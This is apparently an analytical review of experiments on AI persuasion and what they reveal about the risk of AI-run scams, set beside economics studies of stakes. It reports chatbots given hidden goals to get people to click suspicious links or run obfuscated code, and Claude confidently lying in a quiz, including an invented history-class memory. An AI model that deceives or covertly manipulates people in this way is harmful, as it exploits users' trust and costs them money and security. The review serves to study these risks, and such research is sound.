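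The range of bonuses is very narrow, however. At the participants' rate of pay, the smallest was worth two and a half minutes' work and the largest 20 minutes'. The stake doubles three times between 50p and £4, and would have to double another ten times to reach about £4,000. If the AI still extracted 4.9 per cent, it would get about £200 from someone with £4,000 to lose, but the experiment doesn't justify extending the pattern that far. People may begin to think harder at £50 or £500, and even a slow decline in the share extracted would add up over ten doublings. All four bonuses were also windfalls.

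The same experiment included two ways of helping the organisation that cost participants no money. They could click on the screen up to 100 times, raising 3p for it with each click. The AI added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer significant when a single petition about child poverty was excluded. At the end, participants could redirect what they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the original organisation. In the second experiment, participants decided where 25p of the researchers' money should go, and the AI raised the share who chose the organisation by 6.1 percentage points. A persuader can evidently influence where charitable money goes without making people much more willing to give their own.

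### Changing minds and getting people to act

In the petition experiments, how much a version of the AI changed opinions barely predicted how many signatures it won. But the experiments had so few conditions that this correlation is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Random error in each condition's estimate also biases the correlation towards zero.

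Other findings make a real gap more plausible. After the chat, participants rated how much they had learned. Conditions with higher ratings also tended to shift opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The ratings had no such relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first experiment, instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points).

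In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. The most successful let the AI use any combination of the others, and raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points. Leading them from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge added 20.6, and giving them facts about the issue added 16.2. The effects on support for the petition varied proportionally far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. An AI could therefore collect many signatures with a strategy that barely changed opinions.

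The most likely explanation is that the AI affected different people in different ways. In an exploratory analysis, it mainly affected the opinions of participants who had not supported the petition and the signing rates of those who already did. Many of these supporters didn't need persuading and just hadn't got round to signing. Some scams may work in the same way, with the fraudster only having to tell people who already want to invest in cryptocurrency where to send their money.

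In Google DeepMind's health experiments, the AI's effects on beliefs and spending also differed. With manipulative instructions, it persuaded 55 per cent of participants who had preferred the other supplement to change their minds, compared with 46 per cent for the cards, but it had no detectable effect on how many people paid for a trial.

A study that measures only opinions could therefore rank persuaders incorrectly by scam risk. Signatures are a better guide, but signing costs no money, and the strategies that win signatures quite possibly differ from those that get people to give up their savings.

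### Raising money for Save the Children

In their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain in concrete terms what an individual gift achieves, because this strategy had performed well in the petition experiments. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. Participants in the experiment could give at most £1. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best.

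Of the 2,888 people in the experiment, 1,528 talked with the AI, 1,019 with a canvasser and 341, the control group, with a neutral AI. Because the control group was small, the effect of each persuader is less certain than the difference between them. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 16.6 to 26.0 points for the AI's effect, 1.5 to 11.6 for the canvassers' and 11.3 to 18.1 for the difference.

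The 21.3 points in the donation experiment are far more than the 4.9 points in the first petition experiment. Some of the difference may come from better models, since the petition experiment took place in September 2025 with older ones such as GPT-4o. But the donation experiment also differed in almost every other important way. Its AI asked for money outright instead of promoting a petition, used a single tested strategy, and collected for a household name rather than for organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributed.

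The comparison with the canvassers is also limited because they normally raise money from people who can walk away and who pay out of their own pockets. In this experiment, they had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start writing until the other person had replied. The researchers had slowed the AI to human speed in one of their policy experiments, but they did not do so here. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI, although the speed of the replies may have revealed it.

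Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers thought might encourage giving, from emotional appeal to facts about impact. The largest difference, 15.0 points, was in how much the conversation had helped them plan what to do. These ratings are weak evidence of what the AI did differently, because people who feel convinced tend to rate the whole conversation highly, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

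### A second £1, months later

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers invited the participants back. Each returning participant received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much of it should go to Save the Children, this time without a conversation beforehand. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this decision. The gap between them was 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the original gap could have remained. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

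There are at least two explanations. The AI may have persuaded people for a while, after which they forgot its arguments or felt they had already done enough. Or participants may have given more at first partly because they felt obliged to after being asked for ten minutes, in which case the effect would end when the conversation did. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear. They base this on their other experiments, where some changes in opinion did last. The argument doesn't apply to the donations, because no lasting effect on them was found.

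The fading of the effect matters less for scams than for political campaigns, which need voters to stay persuaded until election day. A fraudster who wants a single bank transfer needs the victim to stay persuaded only for the few minutes it takes to make one. Scams that take money repeatedly over weeks need the effect to last longer, but the fraudster stays in touch and can renew it each time. None of the four experiments tested repeated requests.

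### What a donation shares with a fraud

Whether people give to Save the Children or pay a fraudster, a stranger describes a benefit they cannot see, asks for money in writing and wants a decision soon. They have to take much of what the stranger says on trust, and people seem to be bad at judging when they shouldn't. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims in the policy conversations they ran before the donation experiment. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A fraudster with an invented story would benefit from the same weakness.

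The most important difference from fraud is that the charity exists and receives the money. A participant who gives the whole £1 may have made no mistake and may be glad they gave. Fraud requires the victim to believe something false about where the money is going. A higher rate of giving therefore shows that an AI can make people more generous, but does not establish that it can deceive them.

A charity's well-known name also helps to persuade people. Hearing what £1 can achieve convinces only people who trust the charity to spend it properly, and Save the Children has had a century to earn that trust. A fraudster who impersonates the charity can exploit this trust, but one who invents a charity has to build trust from nothing. In Google DeepMind's research, only about one participant in seven gave to the invented non-profits, even though the researchers appeared to back them, which suggests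 that raising money for an unknown charity is harder.

Under the rule for when people comply, a donation experiment tests whether an AI can raise the expected benefit of giving when participants see almost no chance of fraud. A scammer often has to lower the perceived chance of fraud too, but these experiments gave participants little reason to suspect any. Researchers could test whether an AI can overcome suspicion by warning participants that some charities in the study are fake and that money given to those is wasted, then having the AI raise money for a fake one.

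## Experiments with suspicious links, unknown code and false quiz answers

Google's 2024 tests also included requests that gave participants more reason for suspicion than a request to donate to charity. Google told participants that they would be talking with a general chatbot designed to help them learn new things, but did not tell them its secret goal. Depending on the test, that goal was to get them to click on a suspicious link, find the email address of the first author of a particular paper, or run obfuscated JavaScript code, which is deliberately made hard to read, in their browser. *Gemma 2* lists the share of participants who complied with each of four models, all now long out of date.

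| Model | Clicked on the link | Found the email address | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 9% | 11% |

If Google's researchers are right that these results depended heavily on Prolific being a trusted setting, the same people might have been much harder to persuade elsewhere.

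### Was it a mistake to click?

Clicking a link at home can be a mistake because anybody could have sent it. In a study, participants know roughly who is behind the chatbot. To have a good reason not to click, they would have to suspect that the researchers were criminals, or that the chatbot was sending links the researchers hadn't checked. They would also have to believe that opening a page could hurt them even if they typed nothing into it.

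The rule for when people comply shows roughly how strong these suspicions would have to be. Suppose that opening the link is worth 5p to a participant, because they are curious and want to do the job properly, and that a malicious page would cost them £50. They should refuse only if they think the chance that the page is malicious is more than 1 in 1,000. A sensible person could put the chance well below that for a link on a research platform and well above it for a link in an unexpected text message.

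The cover story made clicking even more reasonable. A chatbot that helps people learn would recommend web pages, and a participant who refused to open any might worry about doing the task badly. Google did not describe the link, so readers can't easily judge how suspicious the link looked.

Fewer people complied with the other two requests, but caution is unlikely to be the main reason. About as many people ran the unknown code as found the author's email address, even though running the code is much riskier. Academic papers usually print an author's address, and looking it up harms nobody, while unknown code may be able to act on an account that the person has open in the browser. Both tasks take more effort than clicking a link, and many participants probably didn't know how to run code.

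Trust in the platform also cannot explain why 43 per cent clicked with Gemini 1.0 Pro and only 18 per cent with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, since both groups were on Prolific. Google did not report the number of participants, but with 50 or more per model, a gap that large would be hard to put down to chance. The gap may not reflect persuasive skill either, because Gemini 1.0 Pro got the most clicks but had the least success with the other two requests. It also came last when Google asked participants to role-play a conversation between old friends. About 65 per cent felt a personal connection with it, compared with 80 per cent or more for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2. Perhaps Gemini 1.0 Pro mentioned the link earlier or more often than the other models.

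### Persuasion or obedience

Google published no control group for these tests, so it is impossible to know how many people would have clicked without persuasion. The matched control suggested for donation studies would also work here. An ordinary chatbot would show the same link once and invite people to open it. If 30 per cent of the control group clicked, Gemma 2's persuasion would have added about 4 percentage points, compared with about 29 if 5 per cent clicked.

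Much of the clicking may have been ordinary obedience to a task, like that of Orne's volunteers, who tore up their finished work because a card told them to. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), a small laboratory study, shows how this can happen with a chatbot. The researchers paid 15 people $45 each to test what they believed was a new cybersecurity chatbot. Participants imagined that an employer had sent them a laptop to set up, and worked through five tasks on a simulated Windows computer. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

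Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. In total, they completed 16 of the 30 tasks as the bad chatbot recommended, although the researchers classed them as trusting it in only 11. One participant opened risky ports in the firewall and later said they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help the average person set up a computer securely. Another said, "I trust it because I was told to use it".

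The instructions for most tasks told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, so disobeying the chatbot could feel like disobeying the researchers. Participants also had no internet access, so they had little other information to rely on, and they had nothing of their own at risk. With 15 people and no control group, the study cannot show how common such obedience is. It does show that someone can follow a chatbot's advice without believing it, and a researcher who only counted clicks would record that as successful persuasion.

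Participants resisted bad advice more when they knew something about the subject. Five of the six who received bad advice about the screen lock distrusted it, because they could see the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked. Four of the six told to run several antivirus programs at once trusted the advice, presumably because extra protection sounds sensible. Lit and colleagues also noticed that people trusted the chatbot more when it gave correct directions to a button or menu, even if its advice about what to do there was wrong. A scammer who competently guides a victim through a banking app might gain trust in the same way.

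The email test also involved information, but the address belonged to a stranger and was probably public, whereas scammers usually want the victim's own details. *Power of Words* (2025) is closer to that situation because it studied chatbots that draw private information out of their users. Participants often saw the chatbot's questions as necessary for the task, and found it polite and patient. One thought it was asking for more information so that it could help more effectively. People who ask a chatbot for help at home also have a task to complete, so they may disclose information for the same reason.

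### Newer tests with hidden goals

No published study seems to have repeated the link and code tests with models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still give chatbots hidden goals, but they mostly measure what participants think or plan to do. *The Hidden Puppet Master* measured how much beliefs changed among 1,035 American participants on Prolific who asked an assistant for everyday advice. Some of the assistants served their owner's interests, for example by promoting a product or collecting personal data.

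*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring action. After a conversation of seven to ten turns, participants said whether they planned to act on the chatbot's advice. The researchers then revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive and asked again. The change in participants' answers is a useful measure of how much their reliance on the advice depended on not knowing the chatbot's motive. However, participants who have just learned that a chatbot manipulated them can easily guess how the researchers expect their answer to change.

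*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a British experiment from July 2026, used a recent model that argued for one side of an issue and concealed that it was trying to persuade. Disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment again measured what people thought, so it remains unclear whether today's much more capable models would get more people to click on a link or run code.

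### Arguing for the wrong answer

Google also tested whether its models could make people believe something false. About 100 participants had short conversations with a model about simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The model argued for the correct answer in half the conversations and for the incorrect one in the other half. Before and after each conversation, participants said which answer they thought was right and how confident they were. The table shows the average shift towards the correct answer in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Negative numbers are shifts away from the correct answer.

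| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +20 (±13) | −23 (±14) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | +22 (±5) | −9 (±4) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | +21 (±5) | −1 (±4) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +20 (±5) | −3 (±5) |
| Gemma 2 27B | +18 (±5) | +1 (±4) |

The models were about as good as humans at arguing for the truth but much worse at arguing for falsehoods. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the only model that clearly shifted participants towards falsehoods. The results for human persuaders are very uncertain, though, and the true shift they caused towards falsehoods could be anywhere from 9 to 37 points.

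The shifts towards the truth probably overstate how persuasive the models were. Someone who gets the same question twice may remember the answer or think harder the second time, and Google reported no group that answered twice without a persuader in between. Subtracting one column from the other removes any such drift if it is the same in both. The difference is 43 points for the human persuaders and between 17 and 31 for the models.

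This test also gives some reassurance about demand effects. Participants who changed their answers to please the researchers or the chatbot should have done so whichever answer it argued for. Since participants rarely switched to the wrong answers, few can have been changing their answers for that reason. They may still have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find the right answer, which would have made the models more persuasive when they argued for it and less persuasive otherwise.

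### A quiz with prizes

Google mentioned no payment for correct answers, so participants may have lost nothing by believing a falsehood. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, describes two experiments in which quiz takers and human persuaders could both earn money. The first, in February 2025, included 1,242 Americans from Prolific, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 were paired with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

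Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia, and some asked for forecasts, such as the temperature in New York two weeks later. Others paired the correct answer with an invented one, such as a civilisation called the "Shiamesh". For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The persuader and quiz taker then chatted for at least two minutes. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

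Everyone received £5 for about half an hour. The researchers also paid bonuses of £10 to the 50 most successful human persuaders, to the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader, and to the 25 most accurate of those who worked alone.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Complied when the persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Complied when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
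| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction, so Claude's lead over them was larger when it argued for the wrong answer.

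The compliance rates are larger than these effects because they include people who would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Nearly 30 per cent of answers were wrong even when nobody was misleading the quiz taker. When the researchers excluded 12 questions that over 90 per cent of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, compliance with Claude's wrong answers rose from 45.7 to 50.2 per cent, but the damage to accuracy shrank from 15.1 to 10.9 percentage points. The remaining questions were harder, so more people would have got them wrong anyway.

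Claude must therefore have lowered accuracy more on the easy questions than on the hard ones. If all questions came up equally often, roughly 30 per cent of people answered an easy question incorrectly when Claude argued for the wrong answer, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those working alone. Claude misled some people who would normally have known the answer.

The second experiment had 559 participants, of whom 374 talked with DeepSeek v3 and 185 worked alone. Questions on personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek raised accuracy from 75.3 to 83.6 per cent when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 57.8 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. There were no new human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment on the types of question that both experiments had included. On these, compliance with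 wrong answers was 34.7 per cent for DeepSeek and 28.2 per cent for the humans. DeepSeek and the humans were about equally successful when they argued for right answers. The paper's two AI persuaders both date from late 2024.

Claude's success at lying contrasts with the failure of most of Google's models, but the two tests differ too much to show that models had improved. In the quiz, the researchers told Claude that its partner had agreed to a game in which lying was "part of the fun", which may have made it more willing to lie. Claude also lied very confidently. To a question about whether Charles Darwin had sailed on the Beagle, it replied that his ship was HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history class. An exploratory analysis linked part of its advantage over humans to words such as "absolutely" and "completely".

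Claude's compliance rate started about 13 percentage points above the human persuaders' and fell by about a point with each question, mainly because quiz takers grew more resistant to its wrong answers. Those who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to comply afterwards (60.5 per cent, compared with 72.6). There was no such drop with human persuaders.

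### What the bonus was worth

An accuracy payment gives participants a reason to give the answer they believe, because choosing a wrong answer to be polite or to help the study reduces their chance of a bonus. In the rule for when people comply, the payment adds to the loss from trusting a dishonest partner, so it works against goodwill.

The added loss was very small, however. The 50 bonuses for quiz takers with a persuader totalled £500, or about 71p per person and 7p per question. At their rate of pay, participants earned 7p in about 25 seconds. Because only the best 7 per cent won anything, quiz takers who thought they had already made several mistakes had almost no financial reason to care about the remaining questions. Mild goodwill or a wish to avoid an argument could easily outweigh this incentive.

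Quiz takers who worked alone had about a 14 per cent chance of a bonus, twice that of those with a persuader. If the prize made anyone try harder, it may have helped the solo group more. The persuaders would then look slightly more harmful when they lied and slightly less helpful when they told the truth. This wouldn't affect the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders, because the quiz takers in both groups competed for the same bonuses.

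A larger payment might not have made people check much more, because the researchers had banned web searches and AI tools and threatened to exclude anyone who used them. The ban was necessary to keep the quiz from becoming a test of search speed, but it also ruled out a web search that could have disproved Claude's story about HMS Endeavour within seconds.

### Believing a quiz partner and believing a scammer

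Many scams depend on the victim accepting a false statement, for example that a criminal has broken into their bank account. The quiz is good evidence that an AI can get some people to accept false statements within minutes, and that in early 2025 one model did this better than ordinary people who had a chance of a bonus. Google's test is much weaker evidence, because most of its models failed. Neither test can show how many people would believe a scammer.

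A scammer's lie may be easier to believe than a wrong quiz answer. Many quiz takers already knew who wrote a famous book or which ship Darwin sailed on, but people usually can't tell from memory whether someone has broken into their account. The persuaders in the quiz also had to lie about half the time, which gave people several chances to catch them. A scammer can tell the truth until the one lie the scam depends on, and would probably avoid much of the distrust that quiz takers developed toward Claude.

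On the other hand, quiz takers had little reason to defend their beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that participants lose little by changing their minds and that low stakes can make persuasion easier, though they also cite work suggesting the opposite. Quiz takers also had no reason to distrust their partner beyond a general warning that it might be unhelpful, whereas a call from someone claiming to be the bank may make people suspicious from the start. The target of such a call can also hang up and ring the bank.

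A quiz taker persuaded by Claude only had to select an answer, while someone who believes a fake bank employee still has to transfer the money and may have second thoughts when the amount appears on the screen. The petition experiments suggest that changing minds and getting people to act may take different strategies, so a model that is very good at persuading people to choose false quiz answers could still be mediocre at fraud.

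## Experiments that change how much money is at stake

Only one of the AI persuasion experiments varied its bonus at random, and the largest bonus was £4. Studies of AI therefore provide little evidence about how people behave when they have much more to lose. Economists have tested a far wider range of sums, mostly in simple games without a persuader. Some varied how much participants could give away, others varied how much they could earn by answering correctly, and one team varied how much it paid people to run an unknown program on their own computers.

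*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. Most often, higher pay had no effect on average performance, though it usually made results less varied. The improvements typically came in tasks where people judge better if they try harder. Higher pay also made people less generous and less inclined to take risks. Small stakes may therefore distort tests that ask for donations or investments more than tests of factual knowledge.

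### Real and hypothetical money

Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, tested whether small stakes change how people play. They randomly assigned 756 MTurk workers to play one of four games, either for worthless points or for points worth up to $1. Everyone received 40 cents for taking part. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Players gave away 43.8 per cent on average when the points were worthless and 33.2 per cent when they were worth money, so the game without stakes overstated generosity by about a third.

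Real money made little difference in the other games. In the ultimatum game, where neither player gets anything if the second rejects the offer, offers averaged 46.1 per cent without money and 49.7 per cent with it. Players who give away worthless points can look kind and lose nothing, but an ultimatum offer depends partly on what the first player thinks the second will accept, and that may be much the same for points as for cents.

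The trust game is the closest of the four games to an investment scam. One player sends money to a stranger, the researchers triple it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Players sent 56.6 per cent on average, and Amir and colleagues found no significant difference between points worth money and worthless points. Each version of each game had only about 95 players, so Amir and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference. They also cite an earlier trust experiment in which players sent less when the stakes were very high.

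These results cast doubt on studies such as the role play in which participants told a chatbot how much they would give to Save the Children, knowing that no money would change hands. They probably named larger amounts than they would really have given. But taking a quarter off every hypothetical donation wouldn't reliably correct for this, because studies that compare real with hypothetical stakes have had varied results.

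### From a few dollars to months of wages

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 31 comparisons between higher and lower stakes, all using real windfall money, with 3,233 participants in total. Higher stakes slightly reduced the share that people gave in the dictator game (by 0.14 standard deviations) and had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game (0.02).

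The effect in the dictator game seemed to grow with the gap between the two stakes. Larney and colleagues fitted this line to the data:

reduction in share given (in standard deviations) = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake ÷ low stake).

An eightfold increase in stakes, such as from 50p to £4, gives a reduction of about 0.17, and a hundredfold increase gives 0.44. Going from £1 to £4,000 would give 0.83, which is large by the usual conventions, but no dictator experiment in the data compared stakes more than a hundredfold apart.

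The evidence is thin even for a hundredfold increase in stakes. It comes from two comparisons in Bangladesh, with 45 people each, where the larger stake was about 100 days' wages. People gave a much smaller share at the higher stake (by 1.10 standard deviations) when they decided how much to give, but not when the same choice was described as taking money from the other person (−0.10). The overall trend with stake size was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

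People can give away a smaller share of a larger stake and still lose more money. Someone who gives away 30 per cent of $10 loses $3, while someone who gives away 20 per cent of $100 loses $20. A fraudster cares about the sum, so wealthy targets would not become less attractive if the share fell slowly as the stakes rose.

These games also measure how much people give when nobody tries to persuade them. An AI might add the same share to what people give at every stake, even if they become less generous as the stakes rise. The petition experiment suggests this for bonuses of up to £4.

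Higher stakes can also make people easier to win over. At ordinary stakes, people often reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, giving up money to punish the other player. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) describes an experiment in India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, when a day's wages were about 100 rupees. People rejected equally unfair shares less often as the sum grew, and rejections approached zero at the highest stakes.

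A participant who finds a chatbot pushy can refuse its request on principle and lose only pennies. Refusing is much harder for someone who believes a stranger is offering them several months' income. Small stakes may therefore lead researchers to underestimate the success of scams that promise a large gain, even if they overestimate the success of those that ask for a gift.

### Windfall and earned money

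How people got their money can matter more than how much they have. In an earlier dictator game, not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, yet people still shared the money they had been handed in about 40 per cent of cases. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002), participants earned the money before deciding whether to share it, and 95 per cent kept everything under the same anonymity.

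The two figures come from different experiments, so differences between the participants may explain some of the drop. Earning the money also made people more selfish in the less anonymous version, but sharing almost disappeared only when the experimenter could not see the choices. The size of the stake had no clear effect on people who received the money as a windfall. Larney and colleagues calculate that raising the stake from $10 to $40 reduced the share given by 0.11 standard deviations, but the comparison included only 52 people, so the true effect could be anywhere between a moderate increase and a fairly large decrease.

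This is a problem for every test that asks for part of a bonus. Participants may feel they partly earned the bonus by giving up time for the study, so it probably falls somewhere between a gift and a wage. The MTurk workers whose donations came out of their $2 pay were closer to spending earned money. But researchers can usually see what each person gave in an online study, so moving from a windfall to wages would probably reduce donations less than it did in Cherry and colleagues' experiment.

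A persuader's effect is harder to predict. If people think of the money as theirs, fewer may be close to agreeing, and an AI might add very little. Or so few might donate in the control condition that a good persuader would have more room to increase donations. Researchers could test this by paying everyone £5 for an hour of data entry, or giving everyone £5 as a surprise, and having an AI ask for a donation a week later, when the money would be in participants' own accounts with the rest of their money.

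Whether money was earned or a windfall matters most for scams that ask for a gift, such as fake charity appeals. People who believe they are moving their savings to a safer account don't think they are giving anything away, and being careful with hard-earned money may even make them act faster.

### A month's income for a correct answer

Many scams rely on people's mistakes, and people might make fewer mistakes if more money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. They randomly offered 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130) for a correct answer. The larger sum was slightly more than the median participant's monthly income. The laboratory had a strict rule against deceiving participants, and the instructions said everything in them was true.

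In one of the problems, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In another, a disease affects 1 per cent of women, and a test detects 80 per cent of cases but wrongly gives a positive result to 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8 per cent chance of being ill, but most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. Someone who judges an investment offer by how professional it looks, and forgets how few unsolicited offers are genuine, makes a similar mistake.

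The table shows the approximate share of correct answers. In the card problems, participants had to choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule held.

| Problem | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 38% | 48% |
| Rare event, given as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| Rare event, given as counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
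| Cards about the legal drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the first pair of puzzles was statistically significant. In a sixth task, participants made estimates after seeing an irrelevant number, and the larger bonus did not reduce that number's influence. The students clearly took the money seriously, since they spent 39 per cent longer on each question, but an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one more correct answer in every hundred. Enke and colleagues conclude that most of these errors come from not knowing how to look at the problem, which trying harder does not fix.

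Every student also answered two questions without any bonus. They were slightly less accurate on these than on the questions with the $1.30 bonus, but the questions without a bonus always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain the difference. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two bonuses.

The small accuracy bonus in the quiz where Claude argued for wrong answers may therefore matter less than it seems. A bonus a hundred times larger might have made quiz takers think for longer without helping those who couldn't tell that Claude was lying. Some would probably have done better, as the students did on the bat-and-ball problem, where the obvious answer is wrong but easy to check. Nobody was arguing with the students, though, and a persuader could use the extra time to argue more.

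A high stake would prompt people to think for longer, but scammers often prevent this by hurrying their targets. And if a scam relies on a mistake that more thinking doesn't prevent, a target with a lot to lose may be no safer than a study participant with £1 at stake.

### Paying people to run an unknown program

*It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiment most relevant to the link and code tests, although it did not involve persuasion. In September 2010, the researchers advertised an MTurk task that offered workers the chance to "get paid to do nothing". Workers who accepted learned that they had to download a program for the "CMU Distributed Computing Project" and run it for an hour on a Windows computer. The researchers, some of whom worked at Carnegie Mellon University, had invented the project and did not explain what the program did.

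Participants had to click through a research consent form, but nothing else supported the claim that this was research. The task came from a personal account, the download came from a private website, and the project did not appear on the university's sites. A criminal could have produced the same form and advertisement. The program actually only ran a timer and reported some information about the computer, such as which other programs were open.

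Christin and colleagues posted the task once a week for five weeks and raised the payment each time.

| Payment | Viewed the task | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Share of viewers who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% |

These are minimum figures, because the researchers could not detect the program if a firewall stopped it from contacting their server. Raising the payment made no clear difference below 50 cents, but above that both the number of viewers and the share who ran the program rose sharply. Better-paid workers also followed the instructions more carefully. Of those who started the program, 59 per cent ran it for the full hour when paid one cent, compared with 82 per cent when paid a dollar. Nearly half the completion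 codes submitted in the one-cent week were invalid, which suggests that many workers tried to collect the payment without doing the task.

Half the downloads, chosen at random, asked for administrator access to the computer. On newer versions of Windows, this triggered a warning that the user had to approve. The warning had no detectable effect on how many people ran the program, though some participants may have switched such warnings off.

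#### What participants thought of the risk

Afterwards, 513 participants who had completed the task answered a survey for another 50 cents. About 70 per cent understood that running unknown programs was dangerous. On a five-point scale, they rated the danger of programs downloaded through MTurk at 2.43 on average if they had received 10 cents or less, and at 2.92 if they had received 50 cents or a dollar.

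Christin and colleagues think that the higher payments attracted more cautious people who would have refused a few cents. Alternatively, a dollar for doing nothing may have made people suspicious. But better-paid participants were more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows (about 70 per cent, compared with 54 per cent), which they must have installed before they saw the offer. That supports the first explanation, although the higher payments also attracted more people from richer countries, where pirated copies that don't update may be less common.

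Suppose that malware would cost a worker $50 in time and repairs, and that the payment is their only reason to run the program. Under the choice rule, they should run it for a cent only if they think the chance of malware is below 1 in 5,000, but for a dollar they should accept any chance below 1 in 50. Someone who thinks the danger is real but small could therefore reasonably refuse a cent and accept a dollar.

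Most of the damage from malware may also fall on other people, for example when criminals use infected computers to send spam. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that ignoring security advice is often rational because the effort of following it outweighs the direct losses that users themselves avoid. Some workers may therefore have run the program out of selfishness rather than naivety. One worker, who wrongly believed that the program was scanning for open network ports, was still happy to run it for the money.

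Unlike participants in many later studies, these workers could consult each other, but doing so didn't protect them. Workers on online forums judged the task legitimate because the researchers paid on time and antivirus software didn't flag the program. Neither is good evidence that an unknown program is safe, and a fraudster could build the same reputation by making a few small payments on time. Letting participants in a persuasion study look things up may therefore not reduce compliance.

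The forums also make the effect of payment harder to measure. Since the payment rose every week, the workers who saw the highest offers also had the most time to hear that the researchers did pay. Many workers ignore tasks that pay less than 50 cents, so the people who saw the one-dollar offer were probably different from those who saw the one-cent offer. The rise from 22 to 43 per cent may be partly due to the researchers' reputation and to differences in which workers saw each offer. Randomly assigning the payments would have ruled out both explanations.

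#### Lessons for the link and code tests

In Google's 2024 tests, between 4 and 17 per cent of participants ran unknown code for a chatbot. In 2010, Christin and colleagues got at least 20 per cent of viewers to run a program at every payment level, without any conversation. The figures aren't directly comparable, because running the program was the whole job in the 2010 study, whereas Google's chatbots had to bring up the code during a chat about something else. But paid workers clearly don't need persuading to run unknown code, which makes the lack of a control group in Google's tests a more serious problem.

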